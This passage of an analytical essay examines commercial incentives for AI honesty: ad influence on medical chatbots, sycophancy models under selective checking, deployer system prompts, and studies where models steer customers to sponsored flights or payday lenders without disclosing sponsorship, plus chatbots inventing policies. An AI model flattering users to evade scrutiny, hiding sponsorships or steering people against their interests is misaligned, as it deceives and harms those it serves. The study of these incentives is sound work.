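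The public figures for the ad business don't account for the company's estimated revenue. The company has said that ads appear on 5% of questions and that doctors asked 30 million questions in May 2026, which works out to 1.5 million questions with ads that month. Sacra's *OpenEvidence vs Doximity* estimates the price at $70 to $150 or more per thousand views. At $150, one ad on each of those questions would bring in $2.7 million a year, less than 2% of the estimated revenue. Perhaps advertisers pay far more, each question carries many ads, or the company has other large sources of income. Outsiders can't tell how much the company depends on drug companies.

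That dependence matters because an advertiser would not want a warning about weak evidence to appear beside its drug. No public evidence shows that ads have changed OpenEvidence's answers, but *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes an experiment on general models that shows how they could. Researchers gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases, each with a choice of four drugs. When a clearly labeled ad came before the case, the models chose the advertised drug 47.6% of the time, up from 35%.

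Doctors would struggle to notice the ads' influence. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French account of the study, reports that only 29.9% of the answers mentioned the ad and that the models' stated confidence did not change. The ads shifted recommendations from one acceptable drug to another, not to unsuitable ones. The effect exceeded 20 points for Google's models, but the three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect.

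The researchers put the ad in the text the model read. OpenEvidence shows its ads to the doctor, so if it keeps them out of the model's input, the ads may sway the doctor without changing the model's answer.

### How people react to doubt

If usage decides which tools survive, it matters a lot whether people like a tool that admits doubt. Two 2026 experiments suggest that they don't much like it in the moment, and that they become less doubtful themselves when an AI offers an answer.

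*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six hard questions about details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also ask an AI model, which the researchers chose because it nearly always got these questions wrong. In one version, participants won ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they should have answered only when they were more likely to be right than wrong.

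| With money at stake | Declined | Right | Wrong | Average result over six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 41% | 27% | 32% | Loss of 3 cents |
| AI available on request | 8% | 16% | 76% | Loss of 36 cents |

Without money at stake, people who could ask the AI declined only 2% of the questions, so the payments helped a little. In another experiment, also without money at stake, access to the AI raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. The group with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some participants must have dropped answers they would have got right without it.

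These results exaggerate the everyday danger, because it makes sense to follow an AI that is usually right. They also strengthen the case for candid tools, because a user's doubt helps guard against wrong answers, and a confident tool seems to weaken that doubt.

The other experiment tested whether people like a tool that declines to answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people AI responses to 18 questions. Some responses were true and some were false, and most participants also saw some refusals. People were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 for satisfaction on a five-point scale. Giving a short reason raised the score to 1.9 when the AI refused two of the 18 questions, but made no significant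 difference when it refused four.

People were also more satisfied when they thought the AI was more confident, although this finding was exploratory. When a system was cautious, they did not rate its other answers as more accurate.

Yet participants who had seen refusals rated the system as a whole no lower, on average, than those who had not. The measure a firm uses could therefore determine which tool it chooses. A tool that abstains will look worse if the vendor counts a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on every answer, but abstaining may barely lower its rating if the firm asks staff for their overall opinion at the end of the pilot.

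### Do professionals react the same way?

Both experiments recruited members of the public online, who had little or nothing to lose. Professionals know more and have more at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on automated aids when they were held accountable for accuracy, but they don't know whether larger stakes or a threat to someone's reputation would restore more of the willingness to say "I don't know".

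Expertise only partly protects professionals from being misled by AI. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only about 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

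Professionals also use AI where they are least expert. The Harvard researchers found that clinicians often used OpenEvidence for questions outside their specialty. A heart surgeon who asks about a skin condition knows more than a layperson, but may be no better than the inexperienced radiologists at noticing a wrong answer.

There is less evidence on whether professionals dislike contradiction. In October 2026 the American Medical Association and five specialty societies objected to claims that AI is better informed than doctors (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). They objected to how people portray doctors, which is different from refusing a second opinion. The German radiologists rejected about three-quarters of their software's objections but kept using it. Ben Long, a Mississippi doctor who calls himself an AI skeptic, uses OpenEvidence,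 which costs him nothing. He told the New York Times that he values AI for "challenging your assumptions and why you might be wrong".

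## Do buyers who check answers get honest ones?

Economists have studied for decades whether checking keeps human advisers honest, and several of their models predict that an adviser who cares about looking good will distort the truth even when someone checks the advice. Checking may therefore not be enough to keep AI vendors honest, even though a professional who catches a bad answer can switch to another tool.

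### Employees, newspapers and forecasters

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considered firms that judge their workers subjectively. A manager who can't see how hard an analyst worked might compare the analyst's findings with their own opinion and pay a bonus when the two agree. The analyst then does best by reporting what they guess the manager thinks. The bonus increases effort but reduces honesty, so Prendergast concludes that some firms would do better without incentive pay.

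Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in 2006 that readers can reasonably treat agreement as a sign of quality. If readers think a claim is 80% likely to be true, a perfect newspaper would confirm claims like it 80% of the time. A newspaper that is right only 70% of the time would confirm them 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). A reader who thinks the newspaper is equally likely to be either kind should raise the probability that it is perfect to 56% after a confirmation and lower it to 34% after a contradiction. A weak newspaper therefore gains by confirming what its readers believe. Gentzkow and Shapiro also found that this bias shrinks when readers have independent evidence of the truth, which is encouraging for professionals who check answers.

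*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) is less encouraging. In its model, clients always learn the outcome and judge the expert's ability by comparing it with the forecast. Suppose everyone initially gives a merger an 80% chance of going through, and a banker whose evidence is right 70% of the time finds signs that it will fail. The merger is still 63% likely to go through, so a banker who wants to be right predicts that it will, and the client never learns that the odds have worsened.

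How experts distort their forecasts depends on whether they know how good they are. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's main examples, experts who don't know lean toward what everyone expects, because an extreme forecast suggests poor information. Experts who do know, and whose clients expect their best estimate, have a reason to exaggerate, because better-informed people tend to hold more extreme views. If the experts' evidence is independent, the distortion is the same when they care about their reputation relative to rivals, though this result doesn't cover markets where the expert who looks best gets all the business.

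### A vendor that wants to look as good as advertised

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 1 December 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. A company advertises what its model does best, such as graduate-level mathematics. A user with a legal question doesn't know whether the model is as good at law, and the company would like the user to think it is.

The user starts with a prior, which is what they already believe and have conveyed to the AI. Suppose a lawyer expects a case to settle for $500,000, with a standard deviation of $100,000. The model reads the file and finds evidence that points to $600,000. Because the evidence is imperfect, the best estimate lies somewhere between the two figures:

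estimate = prior + β × (evidence − prior).

Cheng and Reshidi call the weight β precision. It is higher when the evidence is less noisy, and it is not the share of answers that are right. Advertised precision is the weight that a model as good as the company claims would put on its evidence, and domain precision is the weight that the actual model should put on its evidence in the user's field. If advertised precision is 0.9 and domain precision is 0.6, the advertised model would answer $590,000, while the actual model's honest answer is $560,000.

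Cheng and Reshidi call an answer sycophantic when it is shifted from the model's estimate toward the prior, and exaggerated when it is shifted the other way. Here, $540,000 would be sycophantic and $580,000 exaggerated. The company can set a policy in training for turning the model's estimates into answers, but it can't consider each question as it arrives. The user knows the policy but not how good their model is.

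In this setting, a model looks better when its answers are further from what the lawyer expected. The advertised model's estimates would have a standard deviation of about $95,000 around the lawyer's expectation, against $77,000 for the actual model's honest estimates. An answer $300,000 away from the expectation is therefore about ten times as likely to come from the advertised model. An answer that matches the expectation exactly is slightly more likely to come from the actual model, which is weaker. This reverses the newspaper result, because the newspaper could only report yes or no.

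### What a check costs the vendor

The company wants the user to be as confident as possible that the model is as good as advertised. Cheng and Reshidi measure this confidence in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. They show that the company's average loss has three parts:

loss = D(Q‖P) + D₀ × E[α] + E[α × (r − T)²] / 2v.

1. **The answers themselves.** D(Q‖P) measures how far the pattern of the model's answers, Q, differs from the advertised model's pattern, P. The company pays this cost even if nobody checks anything.
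2. **Lower precision.** E[α] is the average chance of a check, and D₀ is what a check costs when the answer is truthful. A less precise model's honest answers tend to land farther from the truth, so checks count against it on average.
3. **Distortion.** T is the model's own estimate, r is the answer it gives, and v is the variance that remains in the advertised model's estimates. The farther an answer is from the model's estimate, the more a check hurts.

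The cost of checking a truthful answer is

D₀ = ½ [x − 1 − ln x], where x = (1 − domain precision) / (1 − advertised precision).

In the settlement example, x is 0.4/0.1 = 4, so D₀ is about 0.81. A lawyer who started with even odds that the tool was as good as advertised would typically put the chance at about 31% after one check, even though the tool had answered honestly.

Cheng and Reshidi prove that truthful reporting is never the company's best policy, however the user checks. The penalty depends on the square of the distortion, so halving a distortion halves the benefit of looking bold but cuts the penalty to a quarter. Some small distortion therefore benefits the company unless the user's pattern of checking exactly cancels the benefit at every answer. No such pattern exists, because the benefit grows without limit for extreme answers, while the loss from being caught with lower precision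 is at most D₀ per answer.

If the user checks every answer with the same probability a, the best policy multiplies each departure from the prior by a factor k, which solves

1/k − (β_L/β_H) k = a β_L (k − 1) / (1 − β_H),

where β_L is domain precision and β_H is advertised precision. With no checks, k is the square root of 0.9/0.6.

| Share of answers the lawyer checks | Stretch factor k | Answer when the model's estimate is $560,000 |
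|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22 | $573,500 |
| 25% | 1.11 | $566,500 |
| 50% | 1.07 | $564,300 |
| All | 1.04 | $562,600 |

Checking helps a lot here, though most of the benefit comes from the first few checks. Even a lawyer who checks everything gets a slightly exaggerated settlement estimate, but the extra $2,600 would rarely matter.

### When users check only the surprises

The result changes if the user accepts answers that match their expectations and checks the others more closely. Every check lowers a weaker model's reputation, so the company gains by giving answers that attract fewer checks, which are now the ones close to the user's own view.

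Cheng and Reshidi show that if buyers check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, every optimal policy is sycophantic for some answers. In the settlement example, their condition holds if the lawyer's checking rate is over about 25 percentage points higher for surprising answers than for expected ones and rises steeply enough between the two. The vendor would still have a reason to flatter the lawyer sometimes even if the lawyer checked every surprising answer and 70% of the others.

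The calculation is simplest for a vendor that advertises near perfection. The best answer then minimizes the chance of a check multiplied by the average squared error the check would reveal. Suppose the lawyer checks half of the answers that exactly match their expectation, and the chance of a check rises steadily to 100% for answers $100,000 away from it. The model's own estimate is still $560,000.

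| Answer | Chance of a check | Average squared miss (1 = $100,000 squared) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.380 |
| $545,500 | 73% | 0.42 | 0.306 |
| $560,000 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.320 |
| $590,000 | 95% | 0.49 | 0.466 |

The best answer is about $545,500. Moving the answer $14,500 toward the lawyer's view reduces the chance of a check by seven percentage points and increases the average error only slightly.

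Fairly light checking can be enough to make sycophancy the best policy for most estimates. In one of Cheng and Reshidi's examples, advertised precision is 0.97, domain precision is 0.3, and the chance of a check rises from zero for expected answers to 25% for surprising ones. The best policy is sycophantic for about 85% of the model's estimates. It exaggerates the rest, which are already so far from the expected answer that exaggerating barely raises the chance of a check.

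The theory also predicts that sycophancy varies by topic. It disappears as the model's precision in the user's field approaches what the company advertises. It also disappears when the model knows almost nothing, because honest estimates would all be close to the prior and reveal the model's ignorance, so the company has to spread them out. Sycophancy becomes more common when the company advertises higher precision without improving the model. A vendor that calls a mediocre legal tool "fiduciary-grade" would therefore have more reason to let it flatter lawyers than a vendor with modest claims.

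### Why a professional might check only surprises

Someone who just wants the best estimate should instead check answers that match their expectations. In the settlement example, a matching answer leaves more doubt for a check to resolve, because a surprising answer is more likely to come from a precise model. If the lawyer starts with even odds that the model is precise and the tool answers truthfully, the remaining variance is about twice as large after a matching answer as after one $300,000 from their expectation.

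Checking surprising answers makes sense only if, as answers become more surprising, the stakes rise faster than the doubt about them falls. In a footnote, Cheng and Reshidi give the example of a user who is responsible for an error only when the answer leads them away from the status quo. Doctors are in a similar position, because the law usually protects them when they follow standard care. Suppose a check costs $100 of a doctor's time, the AI's advice has a 5% chance of being wrong, and harm from departing from standard care would cost the doctor $10,000. Checking advice to depart from standard care saves the doctor $500 on average. Checking advice to follow it saves the doctor nothing, although the patient might benefit just as much.

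Lawyers have a duty to read every case they cite in a court filing, whether or not the case surprised anyone. If lawyers obeyed this duty, the model would predict a little exaggeration rather than flattery. But the duty applies more to the sources in a brief than to the decision to make the argument, and a lawyer who already likes an argument has little reason to check the AI's agreement.

Some evidence suggests that professionals check AI answers more when they disagree with them. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026) asked 61 senior UK cardiologists what they would do if an AI tool contradicted their diagnosis. They said they would order more tests, review the data or ask for a second opinion. The survey didn't cover cases where the AI agrees, so it can't show how large the difference is, and doctors may not do what they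 say in a survey. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI recommendations about patients more, and accepted them more readily, when the recommendations matched their own judgment.

People decide what to check in different ways. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT. Of those who answered the question about checking, 38% said they always verified its output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. The 38% is probably too high, since people tend to overstate how careful they are. One participant checked only answers that "seem wrong or unclear", which is close to checking only surprising ones. But some said their trust depended on how important the question was. If someone checks every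 answer to an important question, whatever it says, the vendor has no reason to flatter them.

### How far the assumptions hold

Cheng and Reshidi's paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show that any company has chosen such a policy. Existing models could be sycophantic for entirely different reasons. The paper cites evidence that models give in more on international law than on elementary mathematics, which fits its predictions, but models might give in more on law simply because they are worse at it.

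The theory models one company choosing a policy and leaves rivals in the background. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about markets with several AI systems, none of whose aims quite match the user's. If some weighted mix of those aims comes close to the user's, competition can serve the user nearly as well as a perfectly aligned system. This holds even if the user tries them all and picks one, as a firm does after a pilot. The mix works when the biases differ, as when one adviser favors settling and another favors going to trial. If every vendor gains by leaning toward the same lawyer's opinion, mixing their aims may not cancel the bias.

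*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) also found that competition worked badly in simulated markets where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as with car repairs. Language models acted as both sellers and buyers. Even when buyers could verify which treatment they had received, the AI sellers mostly set prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable. The AI buyers expected bad service and didn't buy. Human buyers may behave differently, so this is weak evidence about real vendors.

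*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) describes a market in which AI sellers are careful because they want repeat business, and a user who notices a hallucination leaves. Suppose verification costs a seller $1 per answer and cuts the chance of a hallucination from 5% to 1%. Verification is worthwhile only if keeping the customer is worth more than $25 ($1 / 0.04), and a price war could push that value below $25. In the model, the user notices every hallucination. A user who checks only surprising answers will miss many false ones that match what they already believed.

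Cheng and Reshidi also assume that a check reveals the exact truth. They point out that a less exact check would still give a company with a weaker model a reason to avoid scrutiny. That reason would shrink as checks became less exact, and if they revealed almost nothing, the company would go back to exaggerating. It also matters that their model uses continuous estimates, because many professional questions have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a clause is enforceable. For those questions, the newspaper model predicts some pressure to agree even without selective checking.

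The theory treats the user's habits as fixed, although the user knows the company's policy. A lawyer who knew that a tool leaned toward their opinion might check its agreement more carefully, or at least discount it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) models users who do discount it, assuming that leaning the user's way is itself part of the AI's objective. Suppose two partners disagree by $100,000 about what a case is worth, and each gives the AI's answer half the weight in their decision. If the AI leans $30,000 toward each of them and they expect this, they can correct for it, and its advice narrows their disagreement to $50,000. If they expect a lean of only $10,000, they correct too little, and the disagreement narrows only to $70,000. Flattery does more damage when users underestimate it, but the advice can still bring their views closer together.

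Cheng and Reshidi leave out direct rewards for agreement, which would usually add to the effect of selective checking. Their result means that a vendor could remove all such rewards from training and still have a reason to build a sycophantic tool.

### What would make honesty pay

The most complete remedy is to tell users how good the model is in their own field. In Cheng and Reshidi's theory, the company distorts answers only because users are unsure how good the model is. A trusted independent test would remove that doubt, and a vendor that advertised its legal accuracy instead of its mathematics scores would have much less to hide. Mammography programs are closer to having this information than law firms are, because the largest legal vendors have stayed out of the main independent comparisons.

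Paying for accuracy could also help. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the right schedule of payments would restore truthful reports if both sides can verify what the expert said. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, responded to Prendergast by proposing "integrity contracts", under which a worker both makes an effort and tells the truth. A law firm could try something similar by cutting a vendor's fee according to the squared error of its settlement estimates. If the vendor cared only about the fee, it would do best to have its tool report its best estimate. A vendor that also cared about its reputation would still distort the estimates a little, unless the payments exactly offset its gain from doing so. This works only for questions with a measurable outcome, and few vendors accept liability of any kind.

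Users can also keep their opinion to themselves until the AI has answered. The AI can't tailor its answer to an opinion they haven't given, though it may still tailor it to the conventional one. A lawyer who asks "What is this case worth?" reveals less about their own estimate than one who asks whether $500,000 sounds right.

Firms that check only the answers their tool marks as doubtful face a similar problem, because the vendor decides which answers to mark. In the earlier example, a firm checked ten marked answers out of 100, for a total cost of $1,650. A vendor that wanted to avoid scrutiny could mark fewer. To guard against this, the firm could also check ten of the 90 unmarked answers at random. This would raise its expected total to $1,800, still well below the $3,000 cost of checking everything. After 1,000 answers, it would have checked 100 unmarked ones. It should have found at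 most one error among them if the marks worked as promised, but it should expect three if only 97% of the unmarked answers were right.

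## What do companies want from chatbots that serve their customers?

A lawyer who uses a legal AI tool works for the firm that pays for it, and an error in a brief can hurt both. With a chatbot on an airline's website, the airline pays and the passengers get the advice. An organization that offers an AI system to other people is called a deployer, and it can profit from an answer that costs those people money. Suppose the airline makes $60 on a ticket that a rival sells for $150 less. If a candid bot mentioned the rival and the passenger switched, the passenger would save $150 and the airline would lose $60.

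### How a company sets up its chatbot

Customer-service bots usually run on a general model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The company using the bot writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the customer's first message. Customers normally can't see it. The company can also connect the bot to its refund policy, price list and booking system. The table shows instructions that an airline might write.

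| Setting | Possible instruction | What a customer might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Discuss only our flights, bookings and baggage rules | Very little |
| Tone | Be cheerful and brief | A caveat that would have made the answer longer |
| Sales | Offer a seat upgrade before payment | The price of an upgrade they didn't need |
| Competitors | Do not compare us with other airlines | The news that a rival is cheaper |
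| Refunds | Answer only from the attached policy | An exception that a person might have granted |
| Handover | Pass customers to staff after two failed answers | Some time |

Most of these instructions are harmless, and the one about refunds should make the bot more reliable. The one about competitors makes the bot less candid, because it can't mention a competitor's cheaper flight even if it could easily find one.

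Pricing can also discourage vendors from building bots that admit doubt. Intercom has charged companies $0.99 for each conversation that its support bot, Fin, resolves. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom therefore earns $0.99 when a customer believes a wrong answer and leaves, but nothing when Fin passes the customer to a person. Companies have good reason to like paying by results, but under this definition they can also be charged for customers who gave up.

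### What AI developers allow

AI developers limit what deployers can tell a model to do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, sets the goal of meeting the needs of both users and the companies that build on its models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the company's instructions, then the user's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this order fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026 revision.

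A company using OpenAI's model can change many of its default behaviors, but can't have it pose as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. OpenAI can cut off companies that break its policies, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, which covers the February 2025 version. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a company orders its bot never to tell customers how to unsubscribe. The bot may offer a discount first, but it should explain how to cancel if the customer insists.

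Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how Claude should behave and compares the deployer to an employer. Claude should follow unusual instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason. For example, an airline might tell it not to discuss the weather, and a new employee would guess that the airline doesn't want to appear to predict delays. But the airline can't turn Claude against its passengers. Whatever the system prompt contains, Claude should tell people what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and it should not deceive them in ways that damage their interests.

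Both companies prohibit lying more clearly than they prohibit withholding information. An airline's bot can answer "I can't compare us with other airlines" without breaking the rules, and the passenger at least knows to look elsewhere. The bot probably also follows the rules if it recommends the airline's own flight to someone who never asked about rivals.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) applies a stricter standard, the duty of loyalty that a human agent owes to a client. An AI agent would breach this duty if it secretly favored a seller who paid the agent's maker a commission, even if the user still paid less than they had been willing to pay. The standard fits an assistant that shops on someone's behalf better than a store's chatbot, since customers don't expect a salesperson to be their agent.

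### What models do when a company asks them to sell

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that the model favor airlines that paid the site a commission. In the first test, each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored one more than half the time.

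In another test, the customer asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. The researchers checked whether the model brought up a sponsored flight anyway and, if so, whether it disclosed the sponsorship. They also told the model to promote payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans, when necessary for the user's benefit, and then had customers in financial trouble ask it for advice.

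| Model | Recommended the more expensive sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | At least 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% | 0% to 1% |

The middle column covers only the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight. Of these four models, Claude Opus 4.5 protected customers' money best but almost never disclosed the sponsorship. The researchers detected no false statements about price, duration or stopovers from any model, so a benchmark that checked only facts would have given them all perfect scores.

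The customer can lose much more than the company gains. If a site earns a 10% commission on a sponsored flight that costs $1,350, it makes $135, while a customer who could have bought a $600 flight overpays by $750.

When told to put the customer first, most models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time. The models also guessed how rich customers were from details such as their occupation. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who didn't.

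The models date from late 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The prompt also didn't tell the tested models whether to disclose the sponsorship, so a company that wanted disclosure could ask for it. Wu and colleagues argue that websites should therefore be accountable for their bots, along with the models' developers.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table. Both OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 100 of their trials, though the researchers counted any mention of a payday lender as a promotion, including the occasional warning against using one.

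So customers can sometimes get a candid answer by asking for one, if they know they need to. This worked because the model had information on both flights. A table from an airline's own bot might list only that airline's flights and still have every figure right. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) similarly argues that the measures researchers usually use to evaluate AI detect distorted facts but mostly miss the absence of relevant alternatives.

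### Whether customers notice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive. The researchers had randomly labeled a fifth of the catalog as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others a chatbot built on one of five leading models. Afterwards, participants tried to name the books the system had promoted, and anyone who had noticed no promotion scored zero.

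| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that only listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

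Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Persuasion roughly tripled that rate. Adding labels and a warning did not lower it by a statistically significant amount. The five models did not differ significantly either, so a shopper could not have avoided the effect by choosing a site with a better-known model.

The experiment measures how far a bot can steer people more than how much it harms them. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. Participants who had been talked into a book were about as likely as anyone else to keep it when offered a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. A company would see satisfied customers and more sales of the products it promoted, so it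 would have little reason to change the bot.

Customers are not much better at catching plain errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI that may be wrong. It found few direct studies of bots that speak for an organization, so most of its evidence comes from search tools, quizzes and simulated advice. General warnings had the weakest effects. In one randomized trial, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its advice on diagnoses. Describing where a system tends to fail looked more promising than general warnings. Citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

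A company that posts a warning about its chatbot may undermine that warning by marketing the bot as reliable. Blanchard and colleagues point out that calling a tool reliable invites people to treat its answers as already checked.

### When a wrong answer costs the company

Companies want their chatbots to be accurate about at least some things, because a false promise can cost them money. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The reply linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

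Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the refund within a week. After months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted the bot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not pay the refund. It had offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the bot as a separate legal entity. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them. It had to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees. The decision does not make clear whether the bot used AI, as McMillan's *A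 Word of Caution* points out, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply either way.

In April 2025 a support bot for the AI coding tool Cursor invented a restriction on customers. A bug was logging users out when they switched computers. When one of them emailed support, the bot, which signed itself "Sam", replied that each subscription covered only one device. The user posted the reply online, and other customers said they were canceling their subscriptions. A co-founder apologized, and the company began labeling AI replies to support emails.

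Both companies had good reason to fix their bots. But Cursor's customers were programmers who compared their experiences in public, and many wrong refusals would never be discovered. Suppose a bot wrongly tells 1,000 customers that they can't have a C$650 refund they are owed. If 5% of them go to a tribunal and each recovers C$812, the company pays C$40,600 and keeps C$617,500 that belongs to the others. If the bot instead promised the refund to 1,000 people who weren't entitled to it, the company could owe up to C$650,000. The fear of paying damages therefore gives companies more reason to fix errors that favor the customer than errors that favor the company.

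Regulators could correct this imbalance because they can act for many customers at once. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned banks that they could break the law if their chatbots gave customers inaccurate information. The FTC's best-known AI cases are about what vendors claim about their products. In August 2025, for example, it sued Air AI, which sold AI for sales and customer-service calls, for allegedly misleading the small businesses that bought it. Wu and colleagues think that hiding a sponsorship could also violate the FTC's rules on deception.

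### When a candid answer would lose the sale

None of these penalties gives a company a reason to tell customers to buy elsewhere. A passenger can take a screenshot to a tribunal if the airline's bot misstates the refund policy. But the bot says nothing false if it fails to mention that a rival's ticket costs $150 less, and the passenger may never find out.

The main reason for a company to be candid anyway is repeat business. In the airline example, recommending the rival costs the airline $60 in profit. If a loyal passenger is worth $400 in future profit, the recommendation pays for itself only if it makes the passenger at least 15 percentage points more likely to stay loyal (60 / 400). That might happen at a small shop with regular customers. It is unlikely at an airline whose passengers compare prices every time they fly, and a passenger sent to the rival might stay there.

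*AI loyalty* (2020) makes a broader version of this argument. People could safely trust a loyal assistant with private information, so it could offer services that a disloyal one could not or should not. That is a good reason to sell loyal assistants to consumers, but a weaker reason for a store to provide one, because its customers mostly want to know about its products.

Some companies send customers to their rivals. The American car insurer Progressive has shown shoppers its competitors' prices since the 1990s, even when a competitor is cheaper. This wins trust, but it also benefits Progressive. It quotes high prices to drivers it considers risky, and if a rival charges less because it has underestimated the risk, Progressive is better off letting the rival insure them.

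## Does reliability paid for by enterprises reach consumer assistants?

Far more people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Gemini than will ever use a legal research tool. The argument's fifth premise is that what vendors build for professional buyers also reaches these people. This is plausible because the companies that sell AI to banks and hospitals mostly sell the same underlying models to the public.

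### How improvements could spread

Developers put a model through an expensive first stage of training and then adapt it for different products. If a bank's complaints lead a developer to improve how its model reads financial tables, someone asking a consumer assistant about their mortgage will probably benefit too. Gains in reliability transfer best because knowledge and reasoning carry over from one product to another. Candor depends more on post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves toward users, and developers can vary that stage by product.

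A developer that has a test for false agreement can also run it on the consumer version with little extra work. Reputation may matter as well, because a scandal about a flattering consumer chatbot could make a bank's executives doubt the product they were about to buy.

Many people use the same assistant at work and at home, and someone who gets used to frank answers at work might expect them elsewhere. But consumer tastes can also spread to the workplace. In *The next phase of enterprise AI*, OpenAI's chief revenue officer described the company's enterprise sales as "building on our consumer strength" (Dresser, 2026). At Mount Sinai, many doctors adopted OpenEvidence before the hospital group did.

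The clearest public case of business revenue helping consumers is Anthropic's promise in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads. Anthropic explained that it makes its money from enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions, and a company with that income can more easily afford to turn down advertisers. Keeping ads out removes one reason to steer users, but it doesn't make the assistant more willing to disagree with them.

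### Who pays the AI companies

The more a company earns from businesses, the more it should care about what they want. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told shareholders in August 2026 that business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, months earlier than she had expected, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting. In November she described the split as half and half, according to 杨's *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (2026).

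| Company and period | From businesses | From consumers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, start of 2026 | About 40% | About 60% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | About 80% | Most of the rest |
| Alphabet (Google's parent), 2025 | About 15%, through Google Cloud | Nearly three-quarters from advertising |

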